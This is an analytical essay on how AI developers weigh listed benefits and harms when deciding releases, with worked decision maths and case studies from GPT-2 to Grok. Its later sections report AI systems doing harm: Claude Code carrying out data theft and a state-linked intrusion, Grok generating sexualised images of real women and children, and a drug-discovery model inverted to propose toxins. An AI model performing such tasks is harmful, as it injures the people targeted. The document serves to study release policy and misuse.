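Ratings of different products can't show by themselves that people are making a mistake. Cigarettes may really be dangerous and of little use, and solar power may be useful and safe. These were the most extreme items in the Australian experiment, but even without them, the correlation between the average benefit and risk ratings of the other 21 items was −0.62 for the unhurried students. Some of that correlation could also reflect real differences between the products.

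Finucane's team expected the true relationship between risk and benefit to be the opposite. Society tolerates dangerous things that are useful, such as cars, and tends to ban those that aren't, so among the products that remain, high risk should go with high benefit. This hypothesis is plausible, but the team didn't measure the relationship, and cigarettes are an obvious exception.

The experiments with texts are harder to explain this way, since nuclear power was the same technology before and after people read about it. A reader could still reasonably infer the benefit from the risk or the risk from the benefit, for example that a safer power station will shut down less often and so produce more electricity. Real relationships between risk and benefit may also explain the one failure in the replication. Efendic's team suggest people may know that technologies with little benefit are unlikely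 to be very risky, and so don't raise their estimate of the risk when they learn that the benefit is low.

For AI models, the relationship between benefit and risk depends on the capability. A model that makes fewer mistakes about medicine gives more good advice and less dangerous advice, so anyone who infers a lower risk from the higher benefit is right. But finding software flaws is useful for both defence and attack, so Claude Mythos Preview's success at it was evidence of both a larger benefit and a larger risk. People who rely on their general impression would make their worst mistakes with capabilities like this one, because the more the benefits impress them, the more they will underestimate the risk.

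### Picturing an event

People who read an item on a list may also imagine it happening. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

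Some of the students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but they made the same predictions as students who only imagined it. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine, whether or not people have worked out how it might happen. A vivid story about a terrorist with a chatbot could therefore raise a committee's estimate of the danger even if it leaves out the difficult steps between the chatbot's answer and a weapon.

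Imagining benefits can have a similar effect. In a later experiment, homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe. Detailed stories about patients and teachers would push a committee towards release, and those about criminals towards withholding.

Slovic and his co-authors think something like this happened with recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Leading scientists told the public about a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. At first, people praised them for acting responsibly. Then the debate became heated, the most frightening scenarios received the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists soon regretted raising the subject. This is a single case, told from the scientists' side, and other people may have had good reasons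 to worry.

Some harms are also much easier to picture than others. When Slovic's team asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes, their estimates for homicide were almost four times those for diabetes, but diabetes killed about twice as many people. Two newspapers the team examined had reported hundreds of deaths from homicide and only one from diabetes. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the mistake, since editors may also print what readers already care about. But a committee could easily give too much weight to a biological attack and too little to millions of slightly misleading answers. It would probably also underrate small everyday benefits compared with a dramatic cure.

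Carroll's second experiment suggests a limit to the effect. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record. Asking a committee for a specific figure, such as the number of attacks in a year, might make its answer depend less on what its members have just imagined, though one experiment of this size is weak evidence for that.

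## How a list of uses is turned into a decision

Even if a committee avoids these distortions and accurately values every use it has listed, it can still make the wrong decision, because some uses are missing from the list.

Let B be the total expected benefit of releasing a capability and H the total expected harm, counting the uses nobody has named as well as those on the list. The simplest rule is to release the capability if B is greater than H. But the committee sees only part of each total. If its list captures a share cB of the benefit and a share cH of the harm, it compares cB × B with cH × H, and it releases the capability only when

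B/H > cH/cB

If the two shares are equal, the right-hand side is 1 and the committee makes the same decision it would with a complete list, even if both shares are tiny. An incomplete list can change the decision only when one side of it is more complete than the other.

### Two wrong decisions

Suppose a capability has a benefit of 100 and a harm of 70, in whatever unit the committee uses. Releasing it would have a net benefit of 30. But the committee has named half of the benefit (cB = 0.5) and most of the harm (cH = 0.8), so it sees a benefit of 50 and a harm of 56, and refuses. With this list, it would approve a release only if the actual benefit were more than 1.6 times the actual harm, and here it is 1.43 times.

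Now suppose a capability has a benefit of 70 and a harm of 100. An enthusiastic team has named nearly all of the benefit (cB = 0.9) but only half of the harm (cH = 0.5). It counts 63 units of benefit against 50 of harm, so it releases the capability, which does 30 units of net harm.

A longer list can also lead to a worse decision. If the first committee had named only half of the harm, it would have compared a benefit of 50 with a harm of 35 and correctly released the capability. If a safety team had then raised cH to 0.8, the list would have been more complete, but the harm counted would have risen to 56 and the committee would have wrongly withheld the capability. Developers still need to look for harms so they can design safeguards, but this is a reason to look equally hard for benefits.

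Missing uses matter most when the decision is close. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the committee will refuse only if cH is at least ten times cB.

Developers rarely have figures for B or H. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts companies' thresholds for cyber capabilities into expected harm per year under different release conditions. However, its inputs are illustrative guesses, and it does not determine release decisions.

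### Counting only what the release changes

B and H should include only what the release changes. In its draft guidelines, NIST calls the change in harm marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it for models with downloadable weights. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes how much of this harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm, judges how easily society could defend against the added harm, and states the assumptions.

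In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also assessed two examples themselves. They judged that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images of people who had not consented, because users could tune a model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no skill with Photoshop. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. Claude Mythos Preview has since found flaws that older tools had missed for years, so an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

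Without a comparison, a test result can look more alarming than it should. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes an exercise by Soice and colleagues in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise didn't show whether a search engine would have done as well. Later studies that made such comparisons gave a less clear picture of the threat.

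Comparing a model with existing tools for harms but not for benefits can reverse the decision. Suppose a model's uses bring a benefit of 100 and a harm of 70, but existing tools already account for 60 of the benefit and 20 of the harm. The marginal benefit is 40 and the marginal risk is 50, so the developer should withhold the model. A developer that subtracts only the existing harm will compare a benefit of 100 with a risk of 50 and release the model.

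Developers also have to choose what to compare the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines, one without modern AI and one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Some now compare themselves with competitors. Their frameworks let them lower safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

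A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases each add 5% to the risk left by the one before, the risk ends up 63% higher. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore advises developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites, as a comparison, a stricter rule from European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

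If a developer gives less weight to a misuse because a competitor's model already allows it, the developer should also give less weight to the benefits of release, since the competitor's model already provides many of them.

### What restricted access leaves out

Restricted access looks like a way to avoid the choice between B and H, because the developer can admit the people who will do the good things on its list and keep out most of the others. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose multiplying two ratios to judge a restriction. The first is the harm from misuse divided by the value of benign use, and the second is how much the restriction reduces misuse relative to benign use. The product is

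harm prevented / benefit lost

and a figure above 1 favours the restriction.

But a developer can calculate the lost benefit only for uses it has listed. Suppose a capability has a benefit of 100 and a harm of 40, and the list again captures half of the benefit and 80% of the harm. Suppose also that vetting leaves 90% of the listed benefit, none of the unlisted benefit, and 10% of the harm.

| Option | Net benefit on the list | True net benefit |
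|---|---|---|
| Full release | 50 − 32 = 18 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Restricted access | 45 − 3.2 = 41.8 | 45 − 4 = 41 |

According to the developer's list, restricting access prevents 28.8 units of harm and loses 5 units of benefit, a ratio of 5.8, so the developer will restrict access. The true figures are 36 and 55, a ratio of 0.65, so this decision loses 19 units compared with a full release. The list is almost exactly right about the value of restricted access, since vetting admits only the benefits on the list, but it badly understates the value of full release.

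Restricted access may still be the best option. If the harm in this example were 70, restricted access would be worth 38 units and full release only 30. But restricting access also makes it harder for the developer to discover its mistake, since nobody with an unlisted use gets the model. It would help to let people apply for access for purposes the developer hasn't thought of, or to block only the dangerous function and release the rest, as Anthropic tried with Claude Fable 5.

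### Should unnamed benefits count?

People who favour release often argue that users always find more good uses than anybody listed, so a developer should give the unlisted ones some weight. Jang made a version of this argument about GPT-4o's images. Leaving unlisted uses out amounts to estimating their value at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. The best version of the argument estimates their total value without guessing what they will be, as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A developer could look at earlier releases and estimate how much of their value came from uses nobody had listed. If the answer is half, it should double the benefit on its current list.

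The argument is particularly strong for general-purpose models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) attributes the excitement about these models to how many things people might build with them. The uses no one has named yet may be worth more than those already on the list.

However, every step works equally well for harms. The same paper notes that people will apply these models to tasks that nobody has assessed for risk, and Goldstein and Sastry describe the possible malicious uses of a general-purpose system as almost endless. In their example from the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. That didn't happen. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing, including sharing images of child sexual abuse.

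Benefits and harms can come from the same feature. Anderljung and Hazell describe MegaSyn, a program for finding new drugs that penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed this penalty and ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It produced more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

A consistent developer would therefore correct both sides, dividing the listed benefit by cB and the listed harm by cH. If the two shares are equal, both totals grow in the same proportion and the decision doesn't change. So unnamed benefits favour release only if the list is less complete for benefits than for harms, and anyone who makes the argument has to show that it is.

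Most users mean well, so most of the uses they discover will probably be benign. But the rule depends on consequences, and a few harmful uses could outweigh thousands of convenient ones. Harms missing from the list therefore sometimes deserve more weight than missing benefits, even if the list is equally complete for both.

### When a release can't be undone

A developer that withholds a model because it overlooked a benefit can usually release it later, but one that overlooks a harm and publishes the weights can't recall them. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry a defining feature of managing the risk of open-weight models.

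It gives waiting a value that the simple rule leaves out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that publishing a model's weights would do 40 units of net good and a 40% chance that it would do 40 units of net harm. Publishing now is worth

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40 = 8

so the simple rule says to publish. Now suppose that six months of limited use would reveal which is true, at the cost of a tenth of the good. Waiting is worth

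0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 0 = 21.6

because the developer can keep the weights private if the news is bad. If it could instead withdraw the model after only 4 units of harm, releasing it at once would be worth

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 4 = 22.4

and there would be no reason to wait.

The calculation depends on the developer learning something during those six months. It learns very little about what users would do with a model if nobody can use it, so it has to give some people access. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more users got access, including through a programming interface, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had completed the safety evaluations. Waiting loses much of its value if a rival publishes similar weights in the meantime. Some of the lost benefit also can't be recovered, since a patient who dies during the delay gains nothing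 from a later release.

Harm is heavy-tailed when a few rare events account for most of it. Suppose each release in a field brings a benefit of 50 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 100,000 in harm. The expected harm is 100, so every release is a mistake. Yet there is about a 90% chance that 100 releases would pass without a disaster, and a review of them would then find only benefits. The argument for counting unnamed uses relies on estimating them from past releases, and such an estimate can miss the largest harm.

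Benefits can be heavy-tailed as well, because one unforeseen use might lead to a cure. But a cure needs trials, approval and factories, so many people have to cooperate before anyone gains from it, while an attacker may not need anyone's agreement. The worst surprises could therefore plausibly arrive faster than the best ones, at least for capabilities relevant to weapons or infrastructure. For a tool that improves subtitles, the worst case is mild and this asymmetry mostly disappears.

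### Giving defences time

Society can often adapt to a new misuse. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide these adaptations into avoiding the harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. Against AI-written scam emails, for instance, a company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and limit what an attacker could learn from one stolen account. These measures take time to put in place, but an attacker can start on the day of the release.

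Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the problem for software flaws as a game. An AI company chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. The two sides then race over the same flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Each side can attempt one step a week, so a step that succeeds with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average.

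With the success rates that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker who finds the flaw independently needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

and a defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks

to ship a patch. If both get the model at once, the attacker is ready first on average. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes about 12 weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14) and the patch comes first.

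In the full game, giving both sides better and better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, made attacks more frequent and left defenders hardly better off. Withholding the new model from everyone gave defenders no lead either, since both sides kept the old one. The best policy for Mythos Preview was to give it to defenders 24 weeks early, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

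The 24-week figure should not be taken literally, because it falls to 12 if the two sides race over one flaw instead of two, and it depends on success rates estimated by five AI-simulated experts. Landolt and colleagues also picked a cost of delay from the range in which a limited head start is the best policy, so the result partly reflects that choice. That cost includes only what the company loses by withholding the model. Adding what the public loses, including benefits nobody has named, would raise the cost and shorten the best head start. The analysis is more convincing as an explanation of why early access can help defenders than as a guide to how long it should last.

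Delaying release helps much less when there is no defence to prepare. Developers of image models can't issue a patch to protect people whose likenesses others might abuse, and Kapoor and colleagues thought plausible defences against such images would be hard to build.

### When several people can decide

Several laboratories may have the same capability, and it takes only one of them to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show that this leads to too many releases even if everybody cares only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), they assume that each actor estimates the true value V of an action with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, the chance that one actor wrongly goes ahead is

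p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor would release the capability with probability 0.16, but at least one of five would release it with probability 0.58. The group's decision depends on its most optimistic member, whose estimate is likely to be too high.

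In 1859, Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, introduced wild rabbits to the country, as many other people could have done. He reportedly expected a few rabbits to do little harm and to provide "a touch of home, in addition to a spot of hunting". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The opposite error occurs when any reviewer can veto a release, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. Suppose the true value is +1 and each of five reviewers wrongly objects with probability 0.16. The chance that at least one blocks the release is again 0.58. A company that adds a legal review, a security review and a government consultation, each with a veto, will stop more bad releases but also more good ones.

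A majority vote reduces both errors, as the same assumptions show:

| Number of people deciding | Chance of error if any one can release (V = −1) or veto (V = +1) | Chance of error with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Competing companies are unlikely to hold a vote, and they may not know who else has the capability. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor in this position could require a higher estimated value before acting. If the true value of acting varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

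*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensible people would already be cautious. They would reason that their decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, and that in that case the others probably saw something wrong with the paper. The post considers 15 people deciding whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they simply follow their impressions, somebody will almost certainly publish a bad paper. If they reason about the others, each person with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. The post's formulas give a 43% chance that somebody publishes a bad paper and an 18% chance that nobody publishes a good one. This is a big improvement, but a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

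History provides a stronger objection. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Neither reply establishes whether AI developers today release too readily or hold back too much. Commercial pressure to release could add to the curse, while reviewers with vetoes could more than cancel it.

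The calculations also assume that people make independent mistakes. If five laboratories write similar lists and miss the same harm, they will all tend to be too optimistic, and a majority vote among them will approve the release as readily as any one of them would.

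## How the lists compare with what people did after release

After a capability is released, researchers can compare the uses someone listed beforehand with what people did. The comparison is unusually direct for GPT-2 because OpenAI published its list with the announcement and, nine months later, described what people had done with the model.

### GPT-2's benefits, scored

In February 2019, OpenAI named writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition as possible uses. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, listed eight uses they had seen by November.

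| Use seen by November 2019 | Closest entry in February's list |
|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Writing assistants |
| Autocompletion for writers | Writing assistants |
| Chatbots | Dialogue agents |
| Literary art | Writing assistants, on a broad reading |
| Poetry | Writing assistants, on a broad reading |
| Medical question answering | Dialogue agents, on a broad reading |
| Code completion | Writing assistants, on a very broad reading |
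| Games | None |

OpenAI gets three of the eight (38%) on a strict reading and seven (88%) on a generous one, since Solaiman and colleagues themselves describe code completion as help with writing in a programming language. The generous score is easier to accept in hindsight, because "writing assistants" seems to cover code completion once somebody has seen GPT-2 complete a line of code. Few readers in February would have taken the phrase that way.

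Two of the four benefits OpenAI had named, translation and speech recognition, are missing from the table. Solaiman and colleagues mention them only in a general list of systems people could build from language models. Their absence from the table doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about them, because nine months is a short time and the full model wasn't public for almost all of it.

The table also doesn't show how common each use was. The medical entry was a proof of concept whose developer did not intend it for patients. Deep TabNine, the code completion tool, was a more serious product, trained on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Its developer had interned at OpenAI, so OpenAI was perhaps more likely to hear of it than of a similar tool by a stranger.

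Deep TabNine appeared in July 2019, when only the two smallest versions of GPT-2 were public. Staged release thus revealed a benefit that OpenAI hadn't named, in time to inform the last release decision, although developers usually defend the practice as a way to catch harms early.

OpenAI's next list, in its GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), names code and writing completion, grammar help, stories for games, better search results and answering questions. People had already done the first three or four of these with GPT-2. The list no longer includes translation or speech recognition. Copying uses from the last model is a sensible way to write a list, but it won't identify uses that people first find with the new one.

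### GPT-2's misuses and the full release

OpenAI had listed four misuses of GPT-2, including misleading news and spam, and it watched public forums for signs of them. These included anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report plenty of talk about misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The talk had declined by the middle of May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

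They attribute the talk to press coverage of the announcement. Much of that coverage was about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model because of its dangers, so some people may have gotten the idea from the list of misuses.

Skilled groups don't discuss their plans on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out misuse by criminals or states. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and got usable propaganda from it. Adelani and colleagues used the smallest version to write convincing fake reviews for Amazon and Yelp. OpenAI had demonstrated this misuse in February but had not included it on its list.

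When it released the second-largest version in August, OpenAI said that malicious use of it could change the plan to release the largest. It saw none, and published the full model in November. OpenAI also relied on a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found text from each version:

| Version of GPT-2 | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
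| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters (full model) | 6.91 |

The full model scored only 0.19 points above the version anyone could already download, whereas the previous step had added 0.65. That small gain is a fairly good marginal-risk argument for release when the concern is automated spam, where nobody checks each message. The argument is weaker for propaganda because, according to Solaiman and colleagues, the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs, and someone who writes fake news by picking the best of twenty attempts cares more about those than about the average.

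Replication also factored into the decision to publish. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. Publishing would help researchers trying to detect machine-written text, and OpenAI wanted to finish its staged release so that others could use it as a test case.

Benefits played a smaller part in the argument. Solaiman and colleagues say the variety of early uses gave them confidence that a larger model would bring more benefits. Nobody measured how much better the full model was at grammar or code than the previous one, so OpenAI had a figure for the increase in one harm but not for the increase in any benefit.

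The GPT-3 paper reports no successful misuse by low- or mid-skilled groups since GPT-2's release, and professional threat analysts had seen no visible change in the operations of skilled groups. This is reasonable evidence that the release did little harm through amateurs, who talk in the open, but weak evidence about states. The paper also gives a reason to think the harm was small. If a disinformation bot writes sensibly 99% of the time, its operator still has to employ someone to catch the other 1%. The misuses OpenAI had named were plausible, but the model wasn't yet reliable enough for many people to bother with them.

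### GPT-3: watching for propaganda, finding spam

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through a programming interface. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company no longer had to rely on forums to learn about misuse.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had built its rules and detection system mainly around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model for writing code. OpenAI caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. The two examples it gives are spam advertising dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

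OpenAI separates misuses it "didn't anticipate" from those it anticipated but didn't expect to be so common. In the sum from the first section, the first kind is a missing term and the second is a value of n that was too low. OpenAI doesn't say which of its examples are of which kind. Medical spam looks like an underestimate, since spam had been on its lists since 2019. Racist role-play is closer to an omission. The 2019 list included abusive posts on social media, but someone who role-plays with a model may never show anyone the result.

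OpenAI could have thought of the role-play with more brainstorming, but that would not have helped with the spam, because there OpenAI needed to estimate how many people would try it and how soon.

A footnote describes a subtler failure, in which OpenAI listed the right misuse but pictured it too specifically. OpenAI knew of influence operations in which people wrote long misleading articles, so it capped the length of GPT-3's output. When it tested longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the caps had made little difference to policy violations. It came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

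A detection system built to find propaganda should make propaganda look more common than it is. OpenAI's staff still found a lot of other misuse, which makes the surprise more credible. But OpenAI published no counts, and a careful propagandist is harder to catch than someone selling miracle pills, so we can't tell from the post which misuse was more common or did more harm.

Customers also found useful applications that OpenAI had not expected, such as using GPT-3 to summarise large quantities of written feedback, which had previously been infeasible. OpenAI said it did not have a good understanding of the net economic effect.

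### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 OpenAI listed four possible misuses of GPT-2. None had been observed nine months later, but by 2025 people were using the company's models for all four. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that used its models for covert propaganda, scams, cyberattacks and other abuses. Most were adding AI to methods they already had. Its February 2026 report described more propaganda, along with dating scams and fraudsters posing as lawyers.

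Anthropic's reports describe more uses that the early lists lacked. In August 2025 the company described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets, with the model carrying out most of the operation. OpenAI's 2019 list was about writing text, and a reader could not have predicted from it an agent that breaks into a network by itself.

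The August report also described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at foreign companies, earning money for a sanctioned government. They asked for help with interviews, emails and ordinary code, all of which would appear on any list of benefits. These uses were misuse only because of who the users were, so a list of harmful acts would not have included them.

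OpenAI also estimated in its October report that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to check whether something was a scam as to run one. Developers have listed scams as a misuse since 2019 but have rarely included spotting them among the benefits.

Companies can publish only the cases they catch, and they choose which of those to publish. A rise in reported cyberattacks may partly reflect more staff looking for them.

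### Grok: a harm that everyone had listed

Sometimes a harm happens even though it was on the list. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Some did the same with photographs of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The number of victims is less certain than the number of images, because an image alone doesn't show whether an adult agreed to it.

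This use was easy to foresee. xAI's usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, and Kapoor and colleagues had warned in 2024 about open models that people tune to make such images. With Grok, a user could type a short reply under a stranger's photograph and the altered picture would be posted publicly. This meant that far more people could make these images and that victims were more likely to see them.

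X first limited image requests to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. The company could have introduced the second measure before launch, since it required nothing the company learned from the scandal.

The harm was already on the list, and the mistake was in deciding what to do about it. A better method for thinking of uses would have made no difference, and anyone who counts only surprises when reviewing a release will miss cases like this one.

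### Which benign uses grew

Misuse reports cover a small part of what people do. Since 2025, developers have also published large studies of ordinary conversations, using software that classifies each conversation without showing it to researchers.

The ChatGPT launch post (OpenAI, 2022) contained no list of uses to compare with these studies, although one of its sample conversations was about fixing code. In the post, OpenAI asked users to report harmful outputs and help identify "novel risks", with a contest that offered up to $500 in credits, but didn't ask them to report new benefits.

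*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of the product from its launch to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of messages.

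OpenAI's earlier lists matched later use only moderately well. Writing, named in 2019, was one of the three largest uses. Translation, which was missing from the table of GPT-2's uses, had reached 4.5% of messages, slightly more than computer programming at 4.2%. Neither the GPT-2 list nor the GPT-3 list included tutoring. The GPT-3 paper mentioned education as an area of harm, because students might cheat on their essays.

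Health care went from one proof of concept in 2019 to more than 5% of ChatGPT messages, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). Health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing uses at work in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026). Whether health care counts as an omission again depends on how broadly the lists are read, since the GPT-3 list included "answering questions," which covers nearly everything a patient might ask.

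A use can grow even as its share of messages falls. Technical help dropped from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to 5% over the year. But work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages 8-fold, so the total grew almost sixfold and requests for technical help must have more than doubled.

Products also change after launch. ChatGPT handled only text in 2022, but multimedia, such as making images, is now its fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. No one could have expected a list written for the 2022 release to include it, which is a reason to write a new list whenever a product gains a capability.

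Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), which launched its chatbot, listed summarising, search, creative and collaborative writing, answering questions and coding, "and more". Coding did become a common use. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service and programming interface in February, and found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of those on the chat service. But personal use had risen from 35% of conversations to 42% in three months, and coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

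Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows more clearly what personal use includes. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turn from business letters and slides to emotional support, medical questions and investments. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common as usual at six in the evening, and requests for sleep advice peak around five in the morning.

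The launch list's "Q&A" entry covers the recipe, the sleepless user and a question about chemotherapy, but a wrong answer would have very different consequences in each case. Because the entries describe what the model does with text, a reader could score the list as nearly complete and still have learned little about whom the model would help or hurt.

According to Anthropic, the change happened because early adopters favour a few valuable uses, such as coding, while later users use it for a much wider range of things. If so, the uses seen in the first months after a release don't represent later use. People who used GPT-2 in 2019 had to run the code themselves or find a demonstration, which may be why the table contains tools for programmers and poets' experiments but no recipes.

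### How the measuring shapes the answer

The uses researchers find depend heavily on where they look. An article in *Harvard Business Review* based on online forum posts ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. In the ChatGPT data, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. People are presumably more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that corrected their spelling. OpenAI learned about GPT-2's uses from similar sources, such as papers and public demonstrations, so it probably heard more about novel uses than ordinary ones for the same reason.

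Usage data are also incomplete. OpenAI says its figures for individual accounts leave out business accounts and its coding agent, and so probably understate business and technical use. A researcher who saw only these figures could conclude that OpenAI's early lists overemphasized code completion.

The results also depend on how uses are classified. Anthropic sorts conversations using a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up existing jobs. If people started using Claude for something that no job includes, the software would assign it to the nearest task in the catalogue or treat it as personal. People may therefore still have been finding new uses in February, even though almost all the tasks in that month's sample had appeared in earlier ones.

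### From papers to surveillance patents

Unlike chatbot companies, researchers who publish a method usually can't see who uses it. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues looked for traces of use in patents. They analysed more than 40,000 documents, made up of papers from a leading conference on computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images, and the patents that cited those papers.

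Most of the papers and patents that Kalluri and colleagues examined closely made it possible to target human bodies and body parts, for instance by detecting faces or tracking people as they walked. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. They also found that authors often avoided mentioning people and wrote of detecting "objects", a category that included pedestrians.

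An author who uses the word "objects" to describe what a method tracks has less reason to think of surveillance when asked about its impacts, and a reviewer has less reason to raise it. Some NeurIPS authors did name surveillance, though, so the possibility was known in the field.

Patents are weaker evidence of what people did than conversation logs are, because companies patent many things they never build, and a patent may cite a paper that contributed little to it. The fivefold rise also partly reflects the growth of the field. Some surveillance is not misuse under the definition used here, such as a system that detects swimmers in trouble. The study shows that inventors regularly saw ways to use this research for surveillance, but not how much surveillance resulted or how much harm it did.

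### Edison's phonograph

AI releases are recent, so many of the uses on their lists may still come true. An older list allows a longer wait. In 1878, the year after he invented the phonograph, Thomas Edison described its future in the *North American Review*. The version of his list that people usually quote has ten uses:

| Use Edison named | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dictating letters | Offices did this for decades, after a slow start |
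| Books for blind people | Libraries lent talking books on records from the 1930s |
| Teaching elocution | A minor use |
| Playing music | By far the largest use |
| Keeping family voices and last words | Uncommon until cheaper recorders arrived |
| Music boxes and toys | Edison's talking doll failed in 1890, but later toys sold |
| Clocks that speak the time | A novelty; telephone services did it better |
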